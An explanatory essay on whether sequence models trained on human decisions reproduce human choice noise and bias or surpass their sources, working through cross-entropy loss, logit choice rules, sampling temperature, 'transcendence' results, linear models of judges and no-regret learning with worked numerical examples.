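# Do sequence models trained on human decisions copy human choice noise or learn optimal behaviour?

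## The question, the training objective and the terms

A sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The best-known kind is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The items can be words, but they can also be chess moves or key presses in a psychology experiment, in which case the model predicts what a person will do next. A researcher can also let the model act by turning its prediction into a choice. Since people choose inconsistently and sometimes badly, it is not obvious how consistently or how well the model will choose.

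Suppose a laboratory records people choosing between two gambles, one worth 10 points on average and the other 8. Participants see the prizes and the odds but have to judge the averages for themselves, and they choose the better gamble about 73% of the time. A transformer trained on these records and shown the same pair might also choose the better gamble 73% of the time. It might instead choose it every time, if something in the process removes the inconsistency. On gambles where most people make the same mistake, it might copy that mistake.

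In *Transcendence*, a study of chess models, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that a model trained only to match human data can sometimes do better than the humans, contrary to the natural guess that it can at best match them.

Hardly anyone would choose 8 coins over 10, but people choose less consistently between gambles whose average payoffs are hard to compare. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, report that people who see the same pair of similarly valued gambles twice reverse their choice about 25% of the time. When one gamble is plainly better, inconsistency drops to 2.39% in one experiment they cite and 5.48% in another.

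A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. The behaviour policy is the policy of whoever made the recorded decisions. In the log, it assigns 73% to the better gamble and 27% to the other. Imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, means training a policy on recorded actions with supervised learning.

### Noise, bias and the logit rule

Choice noise is variation in a person's choices that the recorded situation does not explain. Economists and psychologists usually describe it with a quantal response model, in which random noise is added to the value of each action, so people choose better actions more often but not always.

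The simplest rule of this family comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who in 1959 set the probability of choosing an option equal to its value divided by the sum of all the values. For the two gambles, that gives the better one a probability of 10/18, or 56%. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) point out in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that the rule doesn't work when payoffs are negative, and that adding the same amount to every payoff changes the probabilities. If people received 100 extra points whichever gamble they chose, the 56% would fall to 50.5%, although the decision would be the same.

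The logit choice rule avoids both problems by using exponentials of the values:

P(better gamble) = exp(10λ) / (exp(10λ) + exp(8λ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2λ))

Only the gap of 2 points matters now, and the parameter λ (lambda) sets how sharply choices respond to it. At λ = 0.5 the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), which is 73%, the figure in the log. The better gamble is chosen 50% of the time at λ = 0, 60% at 0.2 and 98% at 2. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) stress in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* that a value of λ means little without its units. If the same points were counted in hundredths, the λ that gives 73% would be 0.005 instead of 0.5.

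The logit rule can also be read as a description of how a person chooses. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, surveyed models in which a person adds a random amount to the value of each option and picks the option with the largest total. If the random amounts are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the double exponential distribution, the choice probabilities take exactly Luce's form. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that no other distribution gives this result once people choose among three options as well as between two. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended the approach to games, where each player responds noisily to the noisy choices of the others, and fitted it to experimental data.

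Goeree and colleagues trace the noise in these models either to limited rationality or to variables that the analyst has not observed, and say that economists more often take the latter view. McFadden shows that a person whose tastes fluctuate from one choice to the next is formally equivalent to a population of consistent people with different tastes, each of whom chooses once. So the 73% could come from people who each take one gamble with a probability of 73%, or from a population in which 73 in 100 always take that gamble and 27 always take the other. Repeated choices would distinguish the two cases, because people in the first group would switch on 39% of repeats (2 × 0.73 × 0.27) if their choices were independent, while those in the second would never switch. Training data with only one anonymous choice per person can't distinguish them.

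Systematic bias is an error that most choosers make in the same direction, so averaging over people does not remove it. Suppose the worse gamble has a tempting jackpot that makes everyone overvalue the gamble by 4 points, so it seems worth 12 against the better gamble's 10. With λ still at 0.5, people take the better gamble only 27% of the time. Reducing the noise by raising λ to 2 lowers that to 2%. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* fits a curve to choice frequency plotted against the evidence for an option, and measures bias as the curve's sideways shift and noise as the inverse of its slope.

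An experiment by Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, separates the two in real people. They analysed the choices of 155 participants who went through 47 pairs of gambles four times. Any two passes agreed on 80.7% of choices on average, and agreement rose as the session went on. The choices came no closer to the gambles' expected values, however. Participants drifted towards simple rules of thumb instead. They had become less noisy without becoming any better by that yardstick. (The yardstick is debatable, since a cautious person may have good reasons to prefer a safer gamble with a lower average.)

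### Why the training loss leads to the 73%

Most sequence models learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For each recorded choice, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. The payoffs of 10 and 8 are not part of the calculation. Behaviour cloning in robotics uses the same objective for policies that output probabilities, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field.

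Let p be the share of people who took the better gamble, and q the probability that the model gives it. The average loss per choice is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Its slope is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this point is the minimum. The model with the lowest loss therefore predicts 73%.

The result holds for any number of options. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) splits the expected loss into two parts. The first is the entropy of the true distribution of choices, p, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to the model's distribution, q, which measures the mismatch between them. The divergence is the sum over actions of p ln(p/q). Because ln x is never greater than x − 1, this sum is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. *Strictly Proper Scoring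 Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a loss "strictly proper" if only the true distribution minimises its expected value.

The numbers for the two gambles are lopsided. Below are the loss per logged choice for several possible predictions and the amount a model would earn if it acted with the probabilities it predicts.

| Predicted probability of the better gamble | Average loss per recorded choice | Average points earned |
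|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 9.00 |
| 73% | 0.58 | 9.46 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 9.80 |
| 99% | 1.25 | 9.98 |
| 100% | infinite | 10.00 |

If people choose the better of two actions 73% of the time, a model that gives that action a probability of 73% and one that gives it 99% both rank it first, and the second would earn more. But the second model's loss is more than twice as high, and well above that of a model that gives each action 50%. This is because each of the 27% of choices that went the other way has a loss of 4.6 under the 99% model, compared with 1.3 under the 73% model.

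The infinite loss in the last row occurs in practice. *CogJev* (2026) tests decision models on psychology experiments. One model, Jev, gives its probabilities to two decimals. Some of these round to zero for actions that people then took, so Jev's loss is infinite on five of nine prediction targets.

The same study found that models that predicted human choices better did not always play better. In one task, the player can reveal the nodes of a decision tree before moving. The open model Qwen earned 17.40 points per episode there, close to the 17.55 available from revealing every node, but its loss in predicting human choices was 2.464, worse than the 1.634 of uniform guessing. Another model, Laya, predicted people better, with a loss of 1.717, but earned nothing because it stopped immediately in every episode. In a different task, the open model that best predicted human choices also earned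 the most. Overall, a model's loss on human choices is poor evidence of how well it makes decisions.

According to the derivation, the model learns a conditional distribution, which is the frequency of each action given what the record contains. If the record leaves out who is choosing, the best prediction pools everyone's choices. Zhang and colleagues assign each situation to one of k experts at random, so the distribution with the lowest loss is the plain average of the k experts' policies. That average includes people's bad choices. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) gives the example of a human demonstrator who sometimes moves right when the object is on the left. A robot policy that minimises the divergence from the human's policy must match those moves too.

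The mathematics above shows only which predictions minimise the loss for an ideal learner, one that has unlimited data and can represent any distribution. Most situations appear in the training data once or never, so an actual network has to generalise from similar ones, and its predictions can differ from the behaviour policy.

### From predictions to actions

A prediction of 73% is not yet a choice. Somebody has to decide how to draw an action from the model's distribution, and the usual control is the sampling temperature, τ (tau). The standard procedure raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At τ = 1 the model acts with the probabilities it predicts. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it, which moves the 73% towards 100%. Near zero the model always takes its most probable action. In their chess experiments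 Zhang and colleagues used settings from 0.001, which is almost deterministic, up to 1.5. (The formula printed in their theory section applies the exponential to the probabilities themselves instead of their logarithms. At τ = 1 it would not return the original distribution, though it has the same limit near zero.)

The same model can perform quite differently depending on how its actions are drawn from its probabilities. In the Horizon task, another of the experiments in *CogJev*, a reference model fitted to human participants chose the optimal option 74.6% of the time when its actions were sampled and 84.9% when it always took the most probable action. A report that a model "plays like a human" or "plays better than humans" is therefore incomplete without the temperature. For the same reason, Pechon-Elkins and Chun warn that a λ fitted to a language model's choices mixes the model's response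 to payoffs with the temperature setting.

### Repeated choices: bandits and regret

Many of the experiments on this question use bandits. A bandit is a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards, and the player learns about an option only by trying it. The player has to balance trying uncertain options against sticking with the one that has given the best rewards so far. A choice that looks inferior may therefore be a sensible experiment rather than noise. People do also choose noisily in these tasks. Sanborn and colleagues describe a tendency to pick options roughly in proportion to their chances of reward, although always picking the option most likely to give a reward would earn more.

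A trained model can also play a bandit task with its weights fixed, by reading the earlier choices and rewards in its input. This is called in-context decision-making, and it requires the model to reproduce a way of learning.

The standard measure of success over many rounds is regret. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the total loss from the player's choices minus the total loss of the best fixed decision in hindsight. "Loss" here means lost reward, not the training loss. A player is said to have no regret if this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Someone who repeatedly chose between the 10-point and 8-point gambles and took the better one 73% of the time would give up about 0.54 points a round, or 54 points after 100 rounds and 538 after 1,000. A faithful copy of this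 chooser would have regret that grows linearly, because the shortfall per round never shrinks.

### What the labels record

So far the training target has been the action somebody took. Some datasets contain optimal-action labels, which record the best action for the true situation, whether or not anybody took it. A chess engine can supply these labels for positions from human games, and a simulator can supply them for bandits whose average rewards the programmer has set.

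The distinction is easy to miss because the network and the loss can be identical in both cases. Park and colleagues, for example, explain the behaviour of language models partly by assuming that the training text pairs partial, noisy information about a situation with a high-quality action for the true situation. Such data would be much better than a log of ordinary people's choices. If the log of the two gambles had optimal-action labels, every row would name the better gamble, and the cross-entropy derivation would give 100% instead of 73%, at least if the record contains enough information to tell which gamble is better.

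## Theory: training on noisy choices and sampling at low temperature

With unlimited data, a model trained with cross-entropy predicts that people take the better gamble 73% of the time. Real datasets are finite, so a trained model will miss the true figure by some amount. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, work out how large the miss can be. (They call cross-entropy "log loss".)

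In their setting, a learner receives n recorded episodes, each a series of decisions by one "expert". The word only means the person whose choices are in the log. Foster and colleagues stress that the expert's policy need not be optimal, and their guarantee also covers experts who choose partly at random. The learner has a fixed set of candidate policies, Π, and selects the one with the lowest loss on the records. The important assumption is that the expert's own policy is among the candidates. If it is, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

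D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of candidates and D is the Hellinger distance between the expert's distribution over episodes and the learner's. For two distributions p and q, D² is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all outcomes, so it is zero only when p and q are identical.

Suppose the candidates are the 101 policies that take the better gamble 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100% of the time. With 10,000 recorded choices, the bound guarantees with 95% probability that the learner selects a policy between 70% and 76%. With a million choices, the only candidate left is 73%, so the learner takes the worse gamble 27% of the time, just as the expert does.

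A small distance also means similar rewards. If every episode earns between 0 and 1, the average rewards of the expert and the copy differ by at most D. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound to show that a close copy can't do much worse than the expert. But D is the same in both directions, so a close copy can't do much better either.

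Copying a noisy expert takes more data. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the bound on lost reward shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten times the data cuts it to a tenth. If the expert's choices vary, the main term of the bound is proportional to √(σ²/n), and the same reduction takes a hundred times the data. Here σ² measures how much the values of the expert's actions vary around their average. It is 0.79 for the person who takes the better gamble 73% of the time (0.73 × 0.54² + 0.27 × 1.46²) and zero for someone who always takes it. Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid needing this extra data in general.

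In long episodes, a small early slip can take the model into situations that the expert never met, where it slips again. In older analyses of behaviour cloning, the bound on lost reward grew with the square of the number of decisions. Foster and colleagues show that, when the model is trained with log loss, the lost reward need not grow with the length of the episode, as long as the total reward stays within a fixed range and the same network makes every decision. They trained policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and performance did not get worse as the episodes got longer.

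This result assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when it isn't. For example, a model given only the current situation can't represent a person who reacts to earlier outcomes. In the bad cases they construct, some candidate's squared distance from the expert is at most ε², but training selects one whose squared distance is roughly ε² times the number of decisions. They prove that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each step has this problem. Another statistical method avoids it but requires an impractical amount of computation. A transformer is very flexible, but nobody can check that it can represent a person's exact policy, so a copy that looks accurate on single choices could still drift from the person's behaviour over a long game.

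### Pooling several experts

Training data usually comes from many people. Zhang and colleagues consider an ideal learner that predicts the plain average of its experts' policies. They say a model achieves "transcendence" if its average reward in the test situations is higher than that of the best single expert, which is harder than beating the average expert.

Their Proposition 1 is that a model sampled at τ = 1 never meets this standard. Such a model follows the average of the experts' policies, so its expected reward is the average of theirs. Suppose three people take the better gamble 60%, 73% and 86% of the time, which earns them 9.20, 9.46 and 9.72 points. The model takes it 73% of the time and earns 9.46. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the model can at most tie the best expert, and only if all the experts are equally good.

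The result changes at lower temperatures. Proposition 2 shows that a model that always takes its most probable action earns more than the best expert if and only if the model also does so when sampled at every temperature below some positive threshold. The proof is that as τ approaches zero, the sampled policy approaches the policy that always takes the most probable action, so its reward approaches that policy's reward.

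The paper's unusual temperature formula divides probabilities by τ instead of their logarithms, which makes a large difference at moderate temperatures. If the model predicts an option with 73% probability, the paper's formula gives it a 61% chance of being sampled at τ = 1 and 72% at τ = 0.5, while ordinary sampling gives 73% and 88%. The propositions depend only on the limit as τ approaches zero, which is the same for both formulas, so they also hold for ordinary sampling.

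Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts, but the vote is weighted by probability. This can work better than counting each expert's favourite move. Suppose two experts each play the same good move 45% of the time and a different bad move 55% of the time. If each voted only for their favourite, the two bad moves would tie. Averaging their policies gives the good move 45% and each bad move 27.5%, so a model at low temperature always plays the good move.

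Proposition 3 covers a single noisy expert, who picks an action completely at random with probability ρ and otherwise picks the best one. The best action is the most common whenever ρ is below 1. With two gambles and ρ = 0.54, the expert picks the better one the familiar 73% of the time. With 30 possible actions and ρ = 0.9, the expert takes the best action only 13% of the time, but takes each of the others only 3%. A model trained on enough of these choices and sampled near τ = 0 would choose the best action every time.

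In Proposition 4, each expert plays perfectly in its own area and randomly everywhere else. With ten such specialists and 30 actions, the average policy again gives the best action 13% and each other action 3%, the same as the single expert with ρ = 0.9. Sampling at low temperature again gives perfect play. The test has to include at least two of the areas, though, because otherwise one specialist might already play perfectly on all of it.

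Both propositions make the convenient assumption that random choices are spread evenly over all actions, so no wrong action becomes popular. The argument would still work under the weaker condition that the best action is the most common one in every situation. The logit choice rule meets this condition if people value the actions correctly. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of denoising to explain why some of their chess models play above the level of their training games. They add that this is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

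### Temperature as a change in lambda

For someone who follows the logit rule, the effect of temperature has a simple form. The probability of an action with value v is proportional to exp(λv), and ordinary temperature sampling makes it proportional to

exp(λv)^(1/τ) = exp((λ/τ)v)

This is the logit rule with λ/τ in place of λ. A model that has learned the choices of a person with λ = 0.5 and samples at τ = 0.5 therefore acts like a person with λ = 1. For the gambles worth 10 and 8 points, the probability of taking the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%, up from 73%. The derivation holds for any number of options and does not require knowing the payoffs.

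It applies to one chooser, however, and not to a mixed crowd. Suppose half the people choose at random and the other half take the better of our two gambles 96% of the time. The pooled figure is again 73%, and sampling at τ = 0.5 again gives 88%. If the gap between the gambles widens from 2 points to 4, sampling at τ = 0.5 would raise a single logit chooser from 88% to 98%. The crowd takes the better gamble only about 75% of the time, because the random half ignores the larger gap, and the lower temperature raises this to only 90%. Low temperature therefore makes the crowd's choices more consistent but doesn't reproduce those of a single, less noisy chooser.

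Sharpening also reduces variation in choices, whether it comes from mistakes or is deliberate. In rock, paper, scissors, it is sensible to play each move about equally often, and a model that always plays the move that is slightly more common in the data would be easy to beat.

### When people make the same mistake

Bias is the more serious problem. Suppose people see the 10-point gamble as worth only 7 points, perhaps because its description is confusing, and judge the 8-point gamble correctly. With λ = 0.5, they take the better gamble with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or 38%. Sampling at τ = 0.5 doubles λ and lowers that probability to 27%. The table compares these people with those who are only noisy.

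| Sampling temperature | Noise only: better gamble chosen | Noise only: average points | Shared bias: better gamble chosen | Shared bias: average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 9.24 | 44% | 8.88 |
| 1 | 73% | 9.46 | 38% | 8.76 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 9.76 | 27% | 8.54 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 9.96 | 12% | 8.24 |
| near 0 | 100% | 10.00 | 0% | 8.00 |

In the biased case, noise helped people because it sometimes led them to choose the better gamble. A model that removes the noise chooses the worse gamble every time. Raising the temperature would improve the model's score, but never above the 9 points earned by flipping a coin.

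A bias has to be widespread to have this effect, but not universal. If some people see the gamble as worth 7 and the rest see it correctly, the better gamble is still chosen more than 50% of the time in the pooled data until about 65% of people have the wrong value. Below that share, low temperature removes the bias as well as the noise. Above it, the model always takes the worse gamble.

Whether sharpening raises the average score depends on how often each kind of decision comes up. If the noise-only case makes up 80% of decisions and everyone shares the bias in the other 20%, moving from τ = 1 to a temperature near zero raises the average from 9.32 points to 9.60. The gain disappears when biased decisions reach about 42%. A model can therefore have a higher average score than everyone it learned from and still do worse than all of them on some problems.

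### Who answers which question

Proposition 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any given question. People usually write more about what they know, which gives a model another way to do better. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can beat its best source, according to what the training data covers.

"Skill denoising" is the case from the earlier paper. All the experts face the same mix of situations, the test stays within those situations, and sampling at low temperature removes errors that are independent of each other. In "skill selection", the test still stays within the training situations, but different experts face different ones. In "skill generalisation", the test situations never appear in the training data.

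Selection can work even at τ = 1. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other, and each writes 80% of the text in their own field. On a test split equally between the two fields, each person scores 60%. A model trained on their text answers a legal question from the lawyer's distribution with weight 0.8 and from the cryptographer's with weight 0.2, so it is right 78% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). The same holds for cryptography. The model therefore outscores both people, because the field of each question is evidence of who probably wrote the answer.

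Abreu and colleagues prove a condition that any two experts, a and b, must meet for this to happen. Write r_a(x) for the average reward of expert a in situation x, and g(a|x) for the probability that a record of situation x came from a. The condition is that, on average over the test situations,

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

In words, each expert should supply more of the data in the field where that expert is better. For the lawyer and the cryptographer, the expression equals 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6 in both fields). If both wrote equally often about everything, the expression would be zero and the model would only match them.

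The model can beat person a only if the answers it takes from b are, on average, better than a's answers to the same questions, so E[g(b|x)(r_b(x) − r_a(x))] must be positive. To beat b as well, the same inequality must hold with a and b exchanged. Adding the two inequalities gives the condition above.

Adding the two inequalities also loses information, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a is right 90% of the time on everything, b is right 50% of the time on everything, and a writes 60% of all the text. The expression equals 0.08 (0.4 × 0.2), which is positive, but the model is right only 74% of the time, less often than a. Checking the two inequalities separately would have shown this, since b is less accurate than a on everything.

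Selection in who writes about a subject can also make a model less accurate. In an earlier essay, *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) pointed out that the people who talk most about some subjects, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, are the least accurate. If the lawyer and the cryptographer each wrote 80% of the text in the other's field, the model would be right only 42% of the time, well below either of them. Lowering the temperature would probably reduce accuracy further, since the most common answer would often be wrong.

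Generalisation depends on how a model combines what it learned, as well as on the mix of authors. Abreu and colleagues imagine the lawyer and the cryptographer working out together whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal, a question neither could answer alone. A model could do something similar if it stores what it learned from each in a common form and can combine the pieces. They argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that a rule for combining two facts is simpler than a memorised list of all the combinations. All three kinds of transcendence occurred in their simulations, but generalisation was the hardest to get. The argument for generalisation is less secure than those for the other two kinds, because the loss alone doesn't determine what a model predicts in situations it has never seen.

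Cunningham's essay distinguishes doing better than the best individual overall from doing better than whoever gives the best answer to each question. A model can do the first by removing noise and combining what specialists know. Cunningham argues that to do the second, it has to fill gaps between what different people know, start from better assumptions than people do, or use knowledge that people have but can't put into words.

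### Statistical models of human judges

Psychologists found a version of denoising long before transformers. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how likely each of 861 patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists based their ratings on the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the ratings from the 11 scores. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the models, yet 86% of the models agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists whose ratings they were fitted to. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists.

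A regression gives the same rating whenever it sees the same scores, whereas people get tired or distracted. Goldberg used an equation from earlier research to weigh this advantage against what a linear formula misses:

judge's accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

model's accuracy = G × Re

Re is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best linear formula for predicting them (0.46 on average). Rs is the correlation between a psychologist's ratings and the formula fitted to them (0.77). G is the correlation between the outputs of the two formulas (0.68), and C is the correlation between what they leave unexplained (0.08). So departing from their own formulas lowered the correlation between the psychologists' ratings and the diagnoses by about 0.07, and the useful part of those departures raised it by only about 0.05.

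Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a still higher correlation of 0.35. Fitting a regression to these averages lowered it to 0.33. This makes sense if a model helps by removing noise, because averaging had already removed most of it. Goldberg also quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about the information, a model of them will reproduce those misconceptions, which is the same problem as with the gamble that everyone undervalues.

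Later studies mostly agree that models of judges do better than the judges, but the gains are modest. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies and found that the models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the 52 tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the confidence interval for experts included zero.

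Random weights with the correct signs can predict about as well as a regression fitted to a judge's decisions, so the regression's success doesn't show that it extracts the judge's real expertise and discards the noise. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, replaced the judges' weights with random ones, keeping only the correct sign for each variable. In Goldberg's data, the random formulas had an average correlation of 0.30, almost the same as the 0.31 of the models of the psychologists. In three studies that predicted students' success, random weights did at least as well as the judges' weights. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five datasets that Dawes compared.

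Much of the advantage therefore came from adding up sensible variables consistently. The judges' main contribution was knowing which variables mattered and in which direction. A transformer has less of this advantage, because it isn't restricted to simple sums and can learn a judge's odd habits along with the useful ones. Sampling its ratings at τ = 1 also adds the judge's noise back.

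## Theory: why labels of optimal actions still give a smoothed policy

Optimal-action labels remove the human noise described in the previous section. A model trained on these labels can still spread its probability over several actions, because its context may not show the true situation.

Suppose one of two closed boxes holds 10 points and the other holds 8. A hint points to the better box 73% of the time. For each record, somebody writes down the hint, opens both boxes and enters the better one as the label, so every label is correct. But when the hint points left, the label is "left" in only 73% of the records, so the model with the lowest loss gives "left" a probability of 73%. The people who chose noisily produced statistically identical data, so the lowest-loss prediction is the same for both datasets.

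The two models should act differently, though. Always taking the most probable action earned 10 points with the noisy people but earns 9.46 here, and no policy can do better without more information. Sampling at τ = 1 earns only 9.21 points, because the model then follows the hint 73% of the time and finds the better box in 61% of cases (0.73² + 0.27²).

### The probability of being best

The same reasoning works for any hidden situation. Write c for the context, s for the true situation and a*(s) for the best action in it. Among all records with the same context, a share P(a*(s) = a | c) have the label a. As before, the ideal model matches these shares:

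q(a | c) = P(a is the best action | c)

If the context reveals the situation completely, this gives 100% to one action. Otherwise the model's randomness measures what the context leaves out.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove a broader version of this result. In their setup, a "student" network imitates a "teacher" that can see things the student can't. The student minimises its loss by averaging the teacher's policy over the hidden situations that fit what the student sees, weighted by how often each occurs. The teacher doesn't have to be optimal, so the result also covers noisy labels.

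These weights change as the context grows. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) show that the ideal predictor for a mixture of tasks weights each possible task by its probability given the data so far, under Bayes' rule. The model can therefore assign more probability to one action as an episode continues, even though its parameters stay fixed.

However, an action's probability of being best doesn't measure its value. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game called Poisoned Doors. One door gives 1 point but needs a code, which the player can learn by trial and error. Of the other doors, one gives 2 points and the rest take away 2 points each, and the good one changes from episode to episode. A teacher who knows which door this is will always open it. A student without this knowledge learns to choose at random among the doors that don't need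 a code, and if there are ten, it loses 1.6 points per episode on average. The door with the code would earn it 1 point, but that door is never the best one, so it never appears as a label. Lowering the temperature can't help, because the student gives that door a probability of zero.

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also shows that copying an expert who sees the hidden state can fail to produce a near-optimal policy. It proves that copying works under a condition that holds, for example, when each observation fully reveals the state.

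### The theorem of Park and colleagues

Park and colleagues apply the idea to repeated decisions in which the player tries to keep losses low. After each round, the player learns the loss for every action, including the ones not taken. This is called full-information feedback, and it reveals more than bandit feedback, which covers only the chosen action.

The paper's example of training text is an imagined log entry reporting that a user clicked film A three times, film B eight times and film C five times. A survey then gives B as the user's favourite film. The text never records the user's real taste, which the clicks reflect imperfectly and which determines the survey answer.

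Their Assumption 1 puts this formally. A hidden vector z holds the true loss of each action. The context contains t noisy observations of it, ℓ₁ to ℓₜ, written out as text x. The label y is the text that names an action. The joint probability has to split into three factors:

P(z, ℓ, x, y) = P(z, ℓ) × P(x | ℓ) × P(y | z)

The factor P(x | ℓ) implies that the text gives no information about z beyond what the observations contain. Under P(y | z), whoever supplies the label uses the true losses and ignores the observations. In the film example, the user answers from taste and doesn't count clicks. The label can therefore be better than any answer a reader could work out from the context.

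Their Definition 4.1 extends quantal response to a history of losses. The "generalised quantal response" adds up the past losses of each action, adds noise to the totals and takes the action with the lowest result:

total(a) = ℓ₁(a) + … + ℓₜ(a) + ηₜ ε(a)

Here ε(a) is a random draw for action a, and ηₜ (eta) sets the size of the noise after t rounds.

By Theorem 4.1, a model's choices are exactly a generalised quantal response if the true losses and the observation errors both follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, every label is optimal for z, and the model is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss. The theorem also states that such a model can achieve no regret on losses that follow no fixed distribution, even if an opponent chooses them.

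A model's choices can follow a quantal response curve, which economists use to describe error-prone people, even if its training data contains no human errors. Fitting that curve to the choices therefore can't show where their randomness came from.

### The Gaussian case, step by step

Let each true loss z(a) come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ₀². Each observation equals z(a) plus an independent Gaussian error with variance σ². Write S(a) for the sum of the t observed losses of action a. By Bayes' rule, z(a) then has a Gaussian distribution with

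mean = S(a) / (t + σ²/σ₀²)

variance = σ² / (t + σ²/σ₀²)

The prior distribution has the same effect as σ²/σ₀² extra observations with a loss of zero.

The probability that an action is best is the probability that it comes out lowest when one value is drawn for each action from these distributions. Multiplying all the values by t + σ²/σ₀² doesn't change which of them is lowest. It turns the mean into S(a) and the standard deviation into

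ηₜ = σ √(t + σ²/σ₀²)

The value of each action is now S(a) + ηₜ ε(a), as in Definition 4.1, where ε(a) is a standard Gaussian draw. Park and colleagues set σ₀ equal to σ, so their noise scale ηₜ is σ√(t + 1). A very large σ₀ amounts to a flat prior (no expectations beforehand) and gives a noise scale of σ√t.

With two actions, the difference between the two noise terms has a standard deviation of √2 ηₜ. If one action's total loss is lower by D, the model chooses it with probability Φ(D / (√2 ηₜ)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With σ = 1 and a flat prior, a lead of 2 points after 4 rounds gives Φ(2/√8), or 76%, and a lead of 8 points after 16 rounds gives Φ(8/√32), or 92%. The average lead is half a point per round in both cases, but the probability is higher after 16 rounds because they provide more evidence.

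| Rounds seen | Probability of the leading action if its lead grows by 0.5 a round | Probability if its lead stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 76% |
| 16 | 92% | 64% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 57% |

If one action is better by a steady amount each round, its total lead grows in proportion to t while the noise grows only in proportion to √t, so the model eventually settles on that action. If the total lead stops growing, it becomes weaker evidence with more rounds because the noise keeps growing.

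The Gaussian curve is close to the logit curve, so as a function of the difference in average loss per round, the model's choices roughly match those of a logit chooser with λ = 1.2√t/σ. This λ doubles when the record becomes four times as long, whereas a person with a fixed λ would stay equally noisy. Researchers who can vary the length of the record can therefore tell the two kinds of noise apart.

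### Why noise protects against an opponent

The follow-the-leader rule always takes the action with the lowest total loss so far. It works well if the losses come from a fixed distribution, but a simple sequence of losses can make it choose the worse action in every round after the first. In an example that Park and colleagues take from the literature, action 1 loses 5 points in the first round and action 2 loses nothing. In the second round, action 2 loses 10 points and action 1 loses nothing, and these losses swap every round after that.

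After the first round action 2 leads, so the player takes it and loses 10 points. Action 1 then leads by 5, so the player switches to it, but in the next round action 1 is the one that loses 10. The player loses 10 points in every round after the first, or 990 over 100 rounds, although a player who stuck to either action would have lost only about 500.

Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds fresh random noise to the totals before picking the lowest. *Online combinatorial optimization with stochastic decision sets and adversarial losses* (2026) credits James Hannan with devising the method and Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala with popularising it. In the alternating sequence, the leader is never more than 5 points ahead. With a noise scale of 10√t, the player picks the leader 52% of the time after 50 rounds, so the expected loss per round is little more than the 5 points expected from a coin flip.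 The regret is below 30 after 100 rounds and below 300 after 10,000, compared with about 500 and 50,000 for follow-the-leader.

An opponent who knows any deterministic rule can work out the player's next action and assign it a high loss. With two actions, the opponent can give the chosen action a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. The player then loses 1 every round, while the better fixed action loses at most half as much in total. If the player randomises, the opponent may know the probabilities but not which action will be drawn.

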